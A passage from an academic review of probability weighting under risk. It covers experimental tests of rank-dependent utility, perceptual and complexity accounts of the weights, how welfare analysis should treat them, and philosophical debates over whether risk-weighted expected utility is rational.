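| 10% | $2.72 | $1.92 |
| 40% | $4.13 | $2.59 |
| 60% | $7.87 | $6.27 |

These are falls of 23% to 47% when measured as differences in logarithms, as in the paper. Bernheim and Sprenger's own predictions are almost the same, at 22% to 46%. They observed changes between −3% and +3%, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude any change larger than 7%.

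A straight weighting function would also produce no change. To rule this out, Bernheim and Sprenger looked at how k responded when the probabilities changed but the ranks stayed the same. These responses implied that w is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. So the participants seemed to weight probabilities, but without regard to rank.

Participants might also have ignored X because it was the same in both lotteries. In a second experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger therefore raised X by $4 and measured the equal reductions in the other two outcomes that would offset this. This left no common outcome to ignore, and they still found no effect of rank.

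Bernheim and Sprenger's last experiment contradicted both theories. They split one outcome into two slightly different ones, each with half the probability. The 1979 theory predicts that this will noticeably raise the certainty equivalent, and RDU predicts almost no change, but the certainty equivalent fell. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight each probability separately, as in the 1979 theory, but also dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

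### The defence of rank dependence

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argue that the experiments measured shortcuts rather than preferences. In the main experiment, each person answered 980 questions about nearly identical lotteries, with only a few dollars at stake in each comparison. The common outcome, X, was always in the left-hand column, where it was easy to ignore. Someone who ignores X will give the same k wherever X ranks but still respond to the other probabilities. This would explain both main findings of the first experiment.

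It wouldn't explain the second experiment, so the defence there depends on the small stakes and the repetition. Abdellaoui and colleagues calculate that answers based on real preferences should have been very noisy, and take the stable results as a sign that people were following a rule. That is possible, but noisy answers would have been inconclusive too, so the objection is hard to test with these data.

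Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, adds that earlier experiments had already tested the same idea with better procedures. Their results are mixed:

- Wakker, Erev and Weber found no rank dependence in 1994. Weber and Kirsner found it in 1997, after changing the task so that people couldn't simply ignore the common outcome.
- Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg used payoff differences of at least €20 in 2007. Their main results supported rank dependence, but some weights changed even when the ranks didn't.
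- Birnbaum and McIntosh found in 1996 that weights changed with rank in the opposite direction from the one that prospect theory predicts.

Wakker considers the last result more damaging to the theory than Bernheim and Sprenger's, because a constant weight is at least a special case of RDU.

Wakker also raises the identification problem. Bernheim and Sprenger estimated their weighting function from lotteries with a single non-zero prize, so any power of it fits equally well if utility is raised to the same power. Raising the fitted function to the power 1.35 almost eliminates the predicted change when X has a 40% chance. But the adjusted function predicts a fall of about 11% when X has a 10% chance and a rise of about 32% when it has a 60% chance. The objection weakens the claim about how large the change should have been, but this adjustment can't explain why there was no change in any of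 the three cases.

Bernheim and Sprenger answered some of the criticism with a new experiment in 2022, run with Rebecca Royer. According to Wakker, they made the common outcome harder to ignore, reduced fatigue and improved the instructions, and again reported no rank dependence. Wakker replies that most of the payoff differences were still too small and that only one participant in twenty was paid. In the one condition with real payment and a larger difference, $20 instead of $5, Wakker sees a possible effect of rank that the paper didn't test. The new experiment makes it less likely that fatigue or ignoring the common outcome explains the reported lack of rank dependence, but it leaves open whether people respond to rank when more money is at stake.

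### Two outcomes or many

Bernheim and Sprenger's suggested alternative also has serious problems. Wakker considers a lottery with a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes, all between 1 and 1.001, and a 1% chance of nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, weighting each probability separately gives a certainty equivalent of 6.9, almost seven times the best prize. Wakker argues that adding a dislike of many outcomes can't repair the theory, and the evidence for such a dislike is weak. In a count of 17 papers on splitting outcomes, nine mostly found that splitting made a lottery more attractive, three mostly found the opposite, and five found both effects about equally.

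Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, compared RDU with other leading theories by giving 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each, with one choice paid for real. RDU was the best single description of the results. It fitted a majority of individuals best, and EU fitted almost all the others. Yaari's dual theory, in which utility is linear, had virtually no support, so describing most of these people's choices seems to require a curved utility function, whether or not they weight probabilities. But Harrison and Swarthout didn't test a theory with separate weighting for each probability, so their results don't resolve Bernheim and Sprenger's challenge.

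Wakker accepts that some studies find separate weighting about as accurate as rank-dependent weighting for lotteries with up to about four outcomes. The case for rank dependence is stronger with more outcomes, where separate weighting can give absurd values. Rank dependence also fits the common finding that people overweight the best and worst outcomes and underweight those in between. Direct evidence that an outcome's weight changes with its rank is much less consistent.

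Experimenters mostly estimate probability weighting functions from lotteries with two outcomes, where the rank-dependent formula makes no difference. But when an analyst applies a published function to thousands of simulated results, that formula determines nearly all of the weights.

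## Preference, misperception or mistake: why people weight probabilities

A weighting function can predict what someone will pay for a lottery without explaining why. With linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's function, a 1% chance of 100 has a certainty equivalent of about 5.5. Suppose someone with these weights buys this chance for 4. If the extra weight reflects what she cares about, she has gained 1.5. If it comes from misperceiving the 1% or from a mistake, she has paid 4 for something worth 1 to her.

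The certainty equivalent predicts her choice in both cases, but it measures her benefit only if the weighting is a taste. A government deciding whether to restrict lottery tickets has to consider this difference, although a company that sells them can ignore it.

### Hope, fear and disappointment

The taste account holds that people know the probabilities but care about more than the average outcome. In the 1980s the psychologist Lola Lopes asked people to choose between lotteries with very similar expected values but different spreads of outcomes. In *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, Rablen (2023) recounts Lopes's conclusion that each person has a stable tendency to emphasise one end of the range. Some look mainly at the bad outcomes, for security, and others at the good ones, for their potential.

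An inverse-S curve describes someone who pays extra attention to the best outcome out of hope and to the worst out of fear, so she gives less weight to the outcomes in between. If this is why she weights probabilities, explaining the odds to her again shouldn't change her mind.

Rablen derives the inverse-S curve from two simpler attitudes. One is optimism, represented by a concave curve π. The other is a form of loss aversion in which the person compares what she gets with everything else the lottery could have paid, and minds a shortfall more than she enjoys an equal surplus.

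Leave optimism aside for a moment and take a chance p of winning 1. With probability p she wins, and is pleased to have avoided the 0, which had a probability of 1 − p. With probability 1 − p she gets nothing, and is disappointed to have missed the 1. Each feeling contributes p(1 − p), so the two would cancel if she felt them equally. If a shortfall counts 1 + λ times as much as a surplus, a net disappointment of λp(1 − p) remains, which lowers the weight of winning. With optimism included, the weight becomes

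w(p) = π(p) − λπ(p)[1 − π(p)]

For example, if π(p) = p^0.7 and λ = 0.6, a 1% chance of winning has a weight of 1.7% and a 50% chance has a weight of 47%, which is a mild inverse S. In this model, only optimism combined with loss aversion can produce that shape. But the model assumes that π is either concave or convex throughout, so it excludes a person who simply pays more attention to both ends of the range.

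If people feel this disappointment, it is part of how a lottery affects them, so the weights that come from it belong in a measure of benefit. If they expect to feel it but don't, the weights are closer to a mistake.

### A noisy sense of probability

On the perceptual account, the distortion arises when the brain represents the probability, before preferences play any part. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain turns a probability into a noisy internal signal and then makes the best estimate it can from that signal. The signal is most precise near 0 and 1, so people can tell 1% from 2% more easily than 50% from 51%.

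A simplified version shows how this produces an inverse S. Suppose the brain represents a probability by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that stretches the regions near 0 and 1. Suppose also that the signal is always 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance, and that the person has no reason to expect some probabilities more than others.

1. A 10% chance has log-odds of −2.2, so the signal is either −3.2 or −1.2.
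2. If the signal is −1.2, the true log-odds must be −2.2 or −0.2, which means a probability of 10% or 45%. The second is almost three times as likely, because near the middle the same stretch of log-odds covers more percentage points. The best estimate is 36%.
3. If the signal is −3.2, the true probability must be 10% or 1.5%. By the same reasoning 10% is about six times as likely, and the best estimate is 9%.
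4. On average, the person perceives the 10% chance as about 22%.

By symmetry, she perceives a 90% chance as about 78% on average, and a 50% chance as 50%. Each estimate is the best she can make from its signal, although the estimates are wrong on average.

Tong and colleagues prove more generally that, when noise is small, the bias has three parts: a push inward from the ends of the scale, a push away from the regions where the signal is precise, and a pull toward probabilities the person expects to encounter. They argue that the first can't explain the inverse S by itself, because it is strongest at 0 and 1, where the distortion should disappear. The second has the right shape if precision is highest at both ends.

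They looked for this pattern in three existing data sets. In one, 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in an array had a certain colour. In another, 75 people priced lotteries, and in the third, 153 people made a total of 187,150 choices between gambles. They let the data determine how precision varied, and in all three data sets it was highest near 0 and 1. This flexible model beat fixed weighting functions, models with equal precision everywhere and an earlier model based on log-odds, both on data held back from the fitting and after a severe penalty for its flexibility.

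A new experiment with 26 people tested the third part of the bias. The proportions of coloured dots clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. People's estimates moved toward both values, while the precision of their signals followed its usual pattern. A rival theory, in which the brain is most precise about the probabilities it encounters most often, predicts that estimates would move away from the two values.

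The dot experiments are good evidence of misperception, because each array has a correct answer and people miss it in a systematic way. The evidence from lotteries is weaker, because the experimenter states the probability and the model attributes all the weighting to perception. If some people simply care more about the best and worst outcomes, their answers will also look as if they came from a signal that is precise at both ends of the probability scale. A more direct test would be to check whether the people who misjudge dots the most also have the most curved weights.

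Noisy perception also does not explain why weights should depend on rank. A person who misperceives the probability of each outcome separately would weight each one separately, regardless of its rank. Rank would matter if she instead misperceived the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. The disputed tests of rank dependence therefore bear on why people weight probabilities, as well as on which formula describes the weights.

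Ole Peters and colleagues argued in *What are we weighting for?* (2020) that the apparent distortion can be a sensible response to uncertainty about the probabilities. An experimenter knows the true probabilities, but outside the laboratory people have to estimate them from what they have seen. Suppose something has happened once in 100 trials. The estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 1%. A cautious person might add the standard error to the estimated probability of each outcome, then rescale the two so they add up to 1. The rare event then has a weight of about 2% and the common one about 98%. This is reasonable for risks such as floods or burglaries. In an experiment that states the probabilities, it would be reasonable only if people doubted them. If people did it out of habit, it would be a mistake.

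### Lotteries with the risk removed

Misperception of probabilities can't fully explain the pattern if it also appears where there are no probabilities. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. For some questions, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay its contents, a 90% chance of $25. For others, he would open all the boxes and pay the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls the second kind a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery. Someone who values it at anything other than $22.50 has made a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

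The main experiment had 184 participants, recruited online. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and with losses they made the opposite errors, as prospect theory predicts. They made much the same errors with the mirrors, which involved no risk, and on average the pattern was 97% as strong. Participants who departed further from expected value in the usual direction for lotteries also tended to do so for mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors.

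Making the arithmetic easier, by using 4 boxes instead of 100, had little effect. Asking for values by a different method changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. The pattern was stronger in people who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions or did badly on short reasoning puzzles. University students with stakes five times as high showed a weaker pattern, which was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

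Oprea concludes that people approximate because lotteries are hard to value, and that these approximations produce what economists have called probability weighting. He doubts that people's valuations of lotteries reveal their attitudes to risk, though he doesn't deny that they have such attitudes. On this view, the certainty equivalent of 5.5 for a 1% chance of 100 is mainly a poor estimate of the lottery's value.

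### Confusion about the boxes

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their objections on the blog Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery before they valued the lotteries, and four about its mirror before they valued the mirrors. On the first attempt, 75% got at least one of the eight wrong. Among the 25% who got all eight right, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its expected value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

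The valuations were also very noisy. In Oprea's study, 21% of people gave incoherent answers, such as a higher value for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among those who had answered every comprehension question correctly, the rate was still 12.4%.

Careless answers can look like probability weighting because they tend to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose 80% of people correctly value the mirror with ten $25 boxes at $2.50, while the other 20% pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The average answer is $4.50. For the mirror with ninety $25 boxes, it is $20.50 instead of $22.50. Dividing by $25 gives apparent weights of 0.18 and 0.82, although nobody in the group weights anything. The medians are still $2.50 and $22.50. People who are careless about mirrors are probably careless about lotteries too, which would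 produce a correlation between answers to the two kinds of question.

Choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers push the result toward an even split rather than an inverse S. Wu ran an experiment with such choices. According to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not when they faced mirrors. The result only partly supported prospect theory, since just half of them took the 10% gamble.

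Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the reanalysis dropped people with any errors and replaced means with medians at the same time. If we drop those people but keep the means, valuations of mirrors still depart from expected value in the direction of prospect theory on every task, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains strong. He adds that the questions were meant to teach, and that participants made fewer errors as they went through them, so a single early error is poor evidence of lasting confusion. Among people with only one or two errors, even the median valuations of mirrors show the prospect-theory pattern.

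The reply shows that the median hides many errors, and that about three quarters of them go in the same direction in each kind of task. But random answers between $0 and $25 would also miss in that direction more than 80% of the time, because the correct values lie near the ends of the scale. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the errors whether people used a systematic shortcut or just stopped paying attention.

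This may not matter much to Oprea, since inattention is one way people respond to a difficult task. Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They agree that such errors can look like probability weighting and that experimenters have paid too little attention to them. They disagree about how much of the weighting in earlier, simpler experiments came from errors. The much lower rate of incoherent answers in those experiments suggests that errors accounted for less of the weighting than in Oprea's.

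Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, which they expected to apply without risk too, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker also objects that Oprea uses "preference" only for rankings that reflect a person's welfare, while most economists use it for whatever people's choices reveal, mistakes included. In that broader sense, people do have these preferences, and complexity explains why.

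This settles part of the argument, because prospect theory can describe choices correctly even if the choices are mistakes. It doesn't support treating the weights as a measure of benefit, and Wakker and Oprea largely agree on that question.

### Three tests for mistakes that disagree

Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger, who had earlier tested rank dependence, returned to the question with two other economists in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026). They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. They compared three ways of detecting such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

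The researchers studied aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, one of the patterns that weighting is meant to explain, but they didn't estimate weighting functions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and some chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half of the questions and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who went by expected value would take the sure sum half the time. In other questions, all the chances were a fifth as large, and the researchers measured the common ratio effect by how much less often people then chose the safer option.

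In the first test, people fill in a table with the probabilities and payments of each option, so that researchers can see whether they have understood the options. In the second, they rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The third, like Oprea's experiment, checks whether the same pattern appears in riskless versions of the questions, where one answer is plainly better.

| Choices | Took the safe option | Common ratio effect |
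|---|---|---|
| Correct table | 75% | 15 points |
| Incorrect table | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Riskless versions | 64% | 14 points |

By the first test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding, because both are stronger when people understand the options. By the second test, not showing the patterns would be the mistake, because they disappear in the choices people are unsure about. By the third test, both patterns are mistakes.

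Bernheim and colleagues find a flaw in each test. The tables leave many mistakes undetected. In the riskless questions, about a quarter of the people who chose the smaller sum had filled in their tables correctly.

Confidence is hard to interpret because people mean different things by it. When the researchers asked people why they had been less than fully confident about a risky choice, the most common main reason, given in half of the cases, was that they couldn't know what the option would pay, which is true of any gamble, even one that suits the person perfectly.

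Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, dispute this reading. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave that reason. In 74% of the cases where it was the top reason, people said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. So low confidence seems to reflect real difficulty in choosing, but Enke and Graeber agree that it doesn't reliably identify mistakes and say they never meant it to.

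The third test fails mainly because some people mistake the riskless questions for gambles. When participants filled in the tables before choosing, the researchers could see who had done this. Those people took the "safe" option 71% of the time and had a common ratio effect of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points for everyone else. In a further experiment with 1,200 people, the researchers copied Oprea's format and reminded half the participants that the riskless questions involved no risk. With the reminder, the figures were 53% and 2 points. People still chose the smaller sum 27% of the time, but their errors no longer resembled attitudes to risk.

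Oprea suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive in general and take shortcuts in every task. If so, they should also show the patterns more strongly in real gambles. But Bernheim and colleagues found that the patterns there were slightly stronger among people who had made no comprehension errors.

These results weaken the case that the common ratio effect is a mistake, because it persists among people who understand their options and largely disappears when they realise there is no risk. They don't establish that it is a preference, because people can understand both options and still choose badly between them, and none of the three tests reliably detects this. The stakes were also small, so the results may not apply to decisions about a pension or an operation.

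### Keeping, correcting or dropping the weights

An analyst who has to measure benefit can't wait for this dispute to end. Suppose a person's choices fit square-root utility and Tversky and Kahneman's weights. The analyst can keep the weights. She can correct for them by inferring the utility function from the person's choices and applying it to the true probabilities. Or she can reject the valuations as evidence about risk and use another measure, which in the table is expected value.

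| Approach | 10% chance of 100 | 90% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | 3.5 | 51 |
| Correct for them | 1 | 81 |
| Drop the valuations and use expected value | 10 | 90 |

Only the first row predicts what the person will pay, so an analyst forecasting demand should keep the probability weights whether they come from preference, misperception or mistake.

The strongest reason to keep probability weights in a measure of benefit as well is respect for people's own choices. Bernheim and colleagues argue that overruling a free choice requires a high standard of proof, which puts the burden on critics of the weights. They also argue that wrongly concluding that a good choice could be improved is worse than failing to notice a bad one. This argument suits cases where people have understood the odds, give coherent answers and stand by them after an explanation. Those who think it can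 be rational to weight probabilities, as Buchak does, have a further reason to keep the weights.

Wakker argues for correction, as he did in 2001 with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in work on the standard gamble in medicine. They treat the weights as irrational but the utilities as real tastes that policy should serve. Correction works best if people misperceive probabilities, as Tong and colleagues propose, because a patient who misperceives a probability would want her doctor to use the true one. It works less well if the answers are mostly noise, since the estimated utility function will also be unreliable. If the weights are a taste, correction removes something the person cares about.

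Oprea argues that welfare analysis should leave out probability weights. If people value lotteries by rough approximation, their answers reveal little about what they want from risk, and adjusting the answers may not help much. This argument is most convincing when the answers are defective, as when someone values a 10% chance of a prize more than a 90% chance of the same prize. But using expected value instead assumes that the person doesn't mind risk, which is a strong claim when her answers give little evidence of how she feels about it.

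Enke and Graeber suggest a position between taste and mistake. A person may not know exactly how much she minds risk, and may make the best decision she can with that imperfect knowledge. Her choice then isn't the one she would make with full self-knowledge, but a planner who knew no more than she does couldn't choose better for her. Such a planner therefore has no reason to overrule her, but her certainty equivalent measures her benefit only approximately.

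These positions don't always lead to different decisions. Take the person with linear utility who is offered a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. If the ticket costs less than 1, it is a good purchase on any of these positions, and if it costs more than 5.5, she won't buy it. At prices between 1 and 5.5 she will buy it, and whether it benefits her depends on why she weights the 1% so heavily.

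## Whether it can be rational to weight probabilities

A genuine taste can still be unreasonable. Someone who pays 4 for a 1% chance of 100 because she likes to hope may be choosing badly even if she understands the odds. Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends people who weight probabilities by rank. Its theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), has the same formula as RDU, but Buchak offers it as a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose, as Briggs (2015) points out in a review of the book.

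### The argument from means and ends

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article taken largely from the book, treats decision theory as a theory of how to take means to one's ends. Her argument has four steps:

1. To choose rationally is to take good means to one's ends.
2. If one possible outcome of an act gets better and none gets worse, the act becomes a better means.
3. Nothing in the idea of taking means to ends requires the improvement to count in proportion to its probability.
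4. So two people with the same goals and beliefs can reasonably differ in how they trade a likely modest gain against an unlikely large one.

Expected utility theory lets a person decide how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak argues that these two judgements don't settle whether to take something fairly good for certain or a small chance of something much better, and that the person also needs a strategy for pursuing her goals as a whole. Expected utility theory permits only one strategy, which is to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

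Buchak describes two people who prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by assigning both people diminishing marginal utility.

This explanation works for Alice, but it has absurd consequences for Bob. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that anyone who follows expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. They would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth only if the value of an extra dollar fell by at least 1/11 over every $210 of wealth, and so by a factor of more than 10,000 over $21,000. The person with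 linear utility and w(p) = p² also refuses the small bet, which is worth −$47.50 to her, but she will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 if the prize is above $3,000.

Buchak says the weighting function measures "how an agent structures the realization of his aims", which is neither a belief nor a desire. On her view, a cautious person doesn't think things will go badly for her, and doesn't want safety for its own sake.

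### Is the value an estimate?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects the third step. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he argues that the value a person gives an act should be an estimate of the utility it will bring, and that estimates should be expectations.

Buchak explains the argument with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. The person with squared weights values each bet at 25, and someone who follows expected utility values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so her errors are 75 and 25, and his are both 50. Her squared errors add up to 6,250 and his to 5,000, so her estimates are worse than his either way.

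Buchak replies that these estimates don't lead the cautious person to choose anything worse. Squaring and adding the errors also gives a mistake about a good result the same weight as an equal mistake about a bad one, which the cautious person rejects. More fundamentally, Buchak denies that this person is trying to estimate anything. She needs a ranking of acts by how well they serve her aims, and the two sides disagree about what that ranking should be. The reply is consistent, but Buchak accepts that we can then no longer describe the person as trying to estimate accurately what her acts will bring.

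Easwaran reaches a similar view, arguing that the second step requires every outcome's weight to be positive, so that improving any outcome raises the value of the whole. This rules out using expected shortfall, which ignores improvements outside the worst cases, as a complete guide to choice. But the weights need not add up to 1. Making them do so keeps the value between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, which Easwaran calls a convenience.

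For example, we can double all the weights. The even chance of 4 or 0 then has a value of 2 instead of 1, and a sure 4 has a value of 8, which is outside the range of its outcomes. But a sure 1 now also has a value of 2, so the gamble's certainty equivalent is still 1.

The certainty equivalent of 1 means only that the person is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 1. It isn't an estimate of the result, though it looks like one because it is an amount of money between the worst and best outcomes. This gamble never pays 1, and repeated plays would pay 2 on average.

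Easwaran also allows infinite weights, which cannot be rescaled to finite ones. If w(p) = −ln(1 − p), the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the person always prefers the lottery with the better worst outcome. If two lotteries have the same worst outcome, she compares the rest, and her aversion to risk in that comparison can be quite moderate. For example, she finds an even chance of 2 or 0 as good as equal chances of 2, 0.83 and 0. For the person who squares probabilities, the middle outcome would have to be almost the same.

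The traditional rule compares gambles only by their worst cases, so it ranks an even chance of 400 or 0 no higher than an even chance of 4 or 0. Easwaran's version counts every improvement, so it respects the second step, but it violates two of Buchak's axioms, which rule out infinite weights.

It can also leave a lottery without a certainty equivalent. A person with this weighting function prefers an even chance of 4 or 0 to a sure 0, because the gamble might pay 4. But she prefers any positive sure amount, however small, to the gamble, because that amount is better than the gamble's worst outcome. No sure amount is therefore as good as the gamble. So taking means to ends doesn't guarantee that a certainty equivalent exists, and Buchak needs her further axioms to guarantee it.

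### Putting the risk into the outcomes

In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), Pettigrew accepts the preferences that Buchak permits and objects only to how her theory arrives at them. He argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) that expected utility can accommodate all of these preferences if we describe outcomes more fully. His argument is a systematic version of the reply to Allais that getting nothing is worse after turning down a million.

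For example, when the person with squared weights faces the even chance of 4 or 0, the 4 has a decision weight of 0.25, which is half its probability. We can keep the probability at 0.5 and say instead that a 4 won in this gamble gives her half as much utility as a 4 received for certain, or 2 rather than 4. Her expected utility is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, as before. If we do this for every outcome of every act, we get the same preferences with ordinary probabilities.

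Buchak had argued that such redescriptions make expected utility empty. If "4 from this gamble" can have any utility, we can fit any preference, and we can't use one choice to predict the next. Pettigrew avoids this by setting each utility to that of the same outcome received for certain, times a multiplier that depends on the weighting function. Buchak had doubted that there was a consistent way to do this, but she accepts that he has found one.

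Her remaining objection is that the new utilities are a "muddle". Pettigrew's adjustment changes the utilities of the gamble's two outcomes from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0. Adding 10 to all the original utilities changes no preference under either theory, but the adjustment then changes 14 and 10 to 7 and 15, so the worse prize seems to be the better one. Both sets of adjusted utilities represent the same preferences, so we can't use them to determine which of the two redescribed outcomes the person would rather have.

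Pettigrew also has to defend the idea that utility can depend on the act as well as its result. He borrows a moral example from Bernard Williams, in which a person may reasonably think a death is worse if she caused it. That is plausible, but people can make Allais's choices without feeling that they are to blame for anything.

Some philosophers would limit how finely we can describe outcomes. Schwarz quotes John Broome's proposal to distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz disagrees, because people can also have irrational preferences between outcomes. If we accept Broome's limit, Pettigrew's method works only if it is rational to value 4 differently depending on the gamble that produced it. We would then have to settle whether attitudes to risk are reasonable before redescribing the outcomes.

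The redescription doesn't make certainty equivalents easier to use. If the gamble is one outcome of a coin toss and we replace it with a sure 1, we change the act, and therefore the utilities of its outcomes.

### Caring about the chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory fails to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to money. But they think attitudes to risk are desires. On Buchak's own account, a desire is an attitude that we try to make the world fit, and cautious people do this with their attitudes to risk when they hedge bets and turn down gambles. So Stefánsson and Bradley see no need for a separate function to represent an attitude that is neither belief nor desire.

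In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, a person can value chances as well as outcomes, so a half chance of $100 needn't be half as desirable as $100. If she values money linearly but finds a half chance of $100 only as desirable as a sure $25, she is averse to the risk itself. Expected utility theory excludes this by assuming that chances matter only as a means to prizes, so once she knows that she has won, she shouldn't care what her chance of winning was. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that this assumption restricts what people may value, whereas rationality requires only that their values be consistent.

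The mountain climber example in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* makes this easier to accept. The climber doesn't want to die, but she values a climb more if it is dangerous enough to take courage, so some chance of death makes the climb better for her. An increasing weighting function can't represent this preference unless we redescribe the outcomes, because under such a function a higher chance of a bad outcome always makes an act worse.

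A theory of this kind can also allow different attitudes to risk for different goods. A professional gambler may go by expected value in the casino but be very cautious about his health. In REU, he has a single weighting function for both, so only the curvature of his utilities can differ between them.

Stefánsson and Bradley's other test concerns unknown chances. One coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You think heads is equally likely on either coin, yet you may prefer to bet on the fair one, as most people do in similar experiments. REU assigns the two bets the same value because your probabilities are the same. In their theory, the fair coin gives you a chance of one half, while the other gives you a chance of either zero or one. You prefer the fair coin if a chance of one half is more than half as desirable as a chance of one.

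Their solution creates a difficulty for someone like Bob, who values money linearly and is cautious about risk. Suppose he finds a half chance of $100 only as good as $25. On a scale where $100 has a desirability of 1, the bet on the fair coin has a desirability of 0.25. The bet on the other coin has a desirability of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, so he should prefer to bet on the coin he knows less about. We could reverse this preference and keep the figure of $25 by giving both the half chance and the $25 a desirability of 0.71. But then a quarter of the money has 71% of the desirability, so Bob's caution comes from diminishing marginal utility after all. Stefánsson and Bradley notice a similar conflict for someone with linear utility and an inverse-S curve.

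Buchak can also answer the claim that caution must be a desire. Someone who takes an umbrella wants to carry it only in order to stay dry. Similarly, a person can want a hedged portfolio because hedging is her way of pursuing money, without valuing safety as a further goal. Her weighting function is then separate from her ultimate desires, which is all Buchak's account needs. This answer doesn't help with the climber, who seems to value the danger itself.

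### Indifference to a coin toss

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, accept that expected utility rules out some reasonable preferences, but they think REU permits too much. They defend betweenness, which they take to be a requirement of rationality. It implies that if a person finds two options equally good, she should find a coin toss between them just as good. The person with squared weights violates betweenness when she values a coin toss between two prospects, each worth 1 to her, at 0.75.

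Buchak's four steps don't answer this objection. They support letting people depart from the average, but many formulas allow that while still counting every improvement. To get from the four steps to REU, she also has to value lotteries in layers, starting from the worst outcome. This is natural, as she says, but the means-ends idea doesn't require it.

Williamson and Bottomley prefer weighted-linear utility, a theory that economists developed in the late 1970s. It gives each outcome a weight that depends on what the outcome is, not on its rank:

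V = [p₁g(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)]

The function g is always positive, and if it is constant, the formula reduces to expected utility. Suppose utility equals money and a person gives an outcome of 0 three times the weight of an outcome of 1 or 4. She values an even chance of 4 or 0 at (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 + 1.5) = 1. She values a coin toss between that gamble and a sure 1 at (0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75), which is also 1.

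A lottery is worth 1 when its possible surpluses above 1 balance its shortfalls below 1, after multiplying each by its probability and weight. If two lotteries balance in this way, any mixture of them does too.

The theory also permits Allais's choices. Buchak assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to getting nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If these outcomes have weights of 12, 1.5 and 1, A (the sure million) is worth 1 and B is worth 0.987, so this person chooses A. She also chooses D, because a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.018 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.015. With these utilities, she prefers A to B only if the weight on getting nothing is more than ten times the weight on $5 million.

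Williamson and Bottomley see a further advantage in letting attitudes to risk depend on the stakes. They argue that under both expected utility and REU, risk has to matter in the same way whether someone is gambling for loose change or for millions. Weights attached to outcomes can differ between small and large stakes.

That freedom has drawbacks. With rank-dependent weights, better prizes always make a lottery better if the weighting function is increasing. With weighted-linear utility, whether they do depends on g and u together. If utility equals money and g(x) = 1/(1 + x)², for example, an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.2, but an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 0.15. The larger prize gets so little weight that it makes the gamble worse, which violates the second step of Buchak's argument. An analyst also has to find a weight for every outcome, and if a person's caution varies with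 the stakes, the theory has less of a steady character trait to describe.

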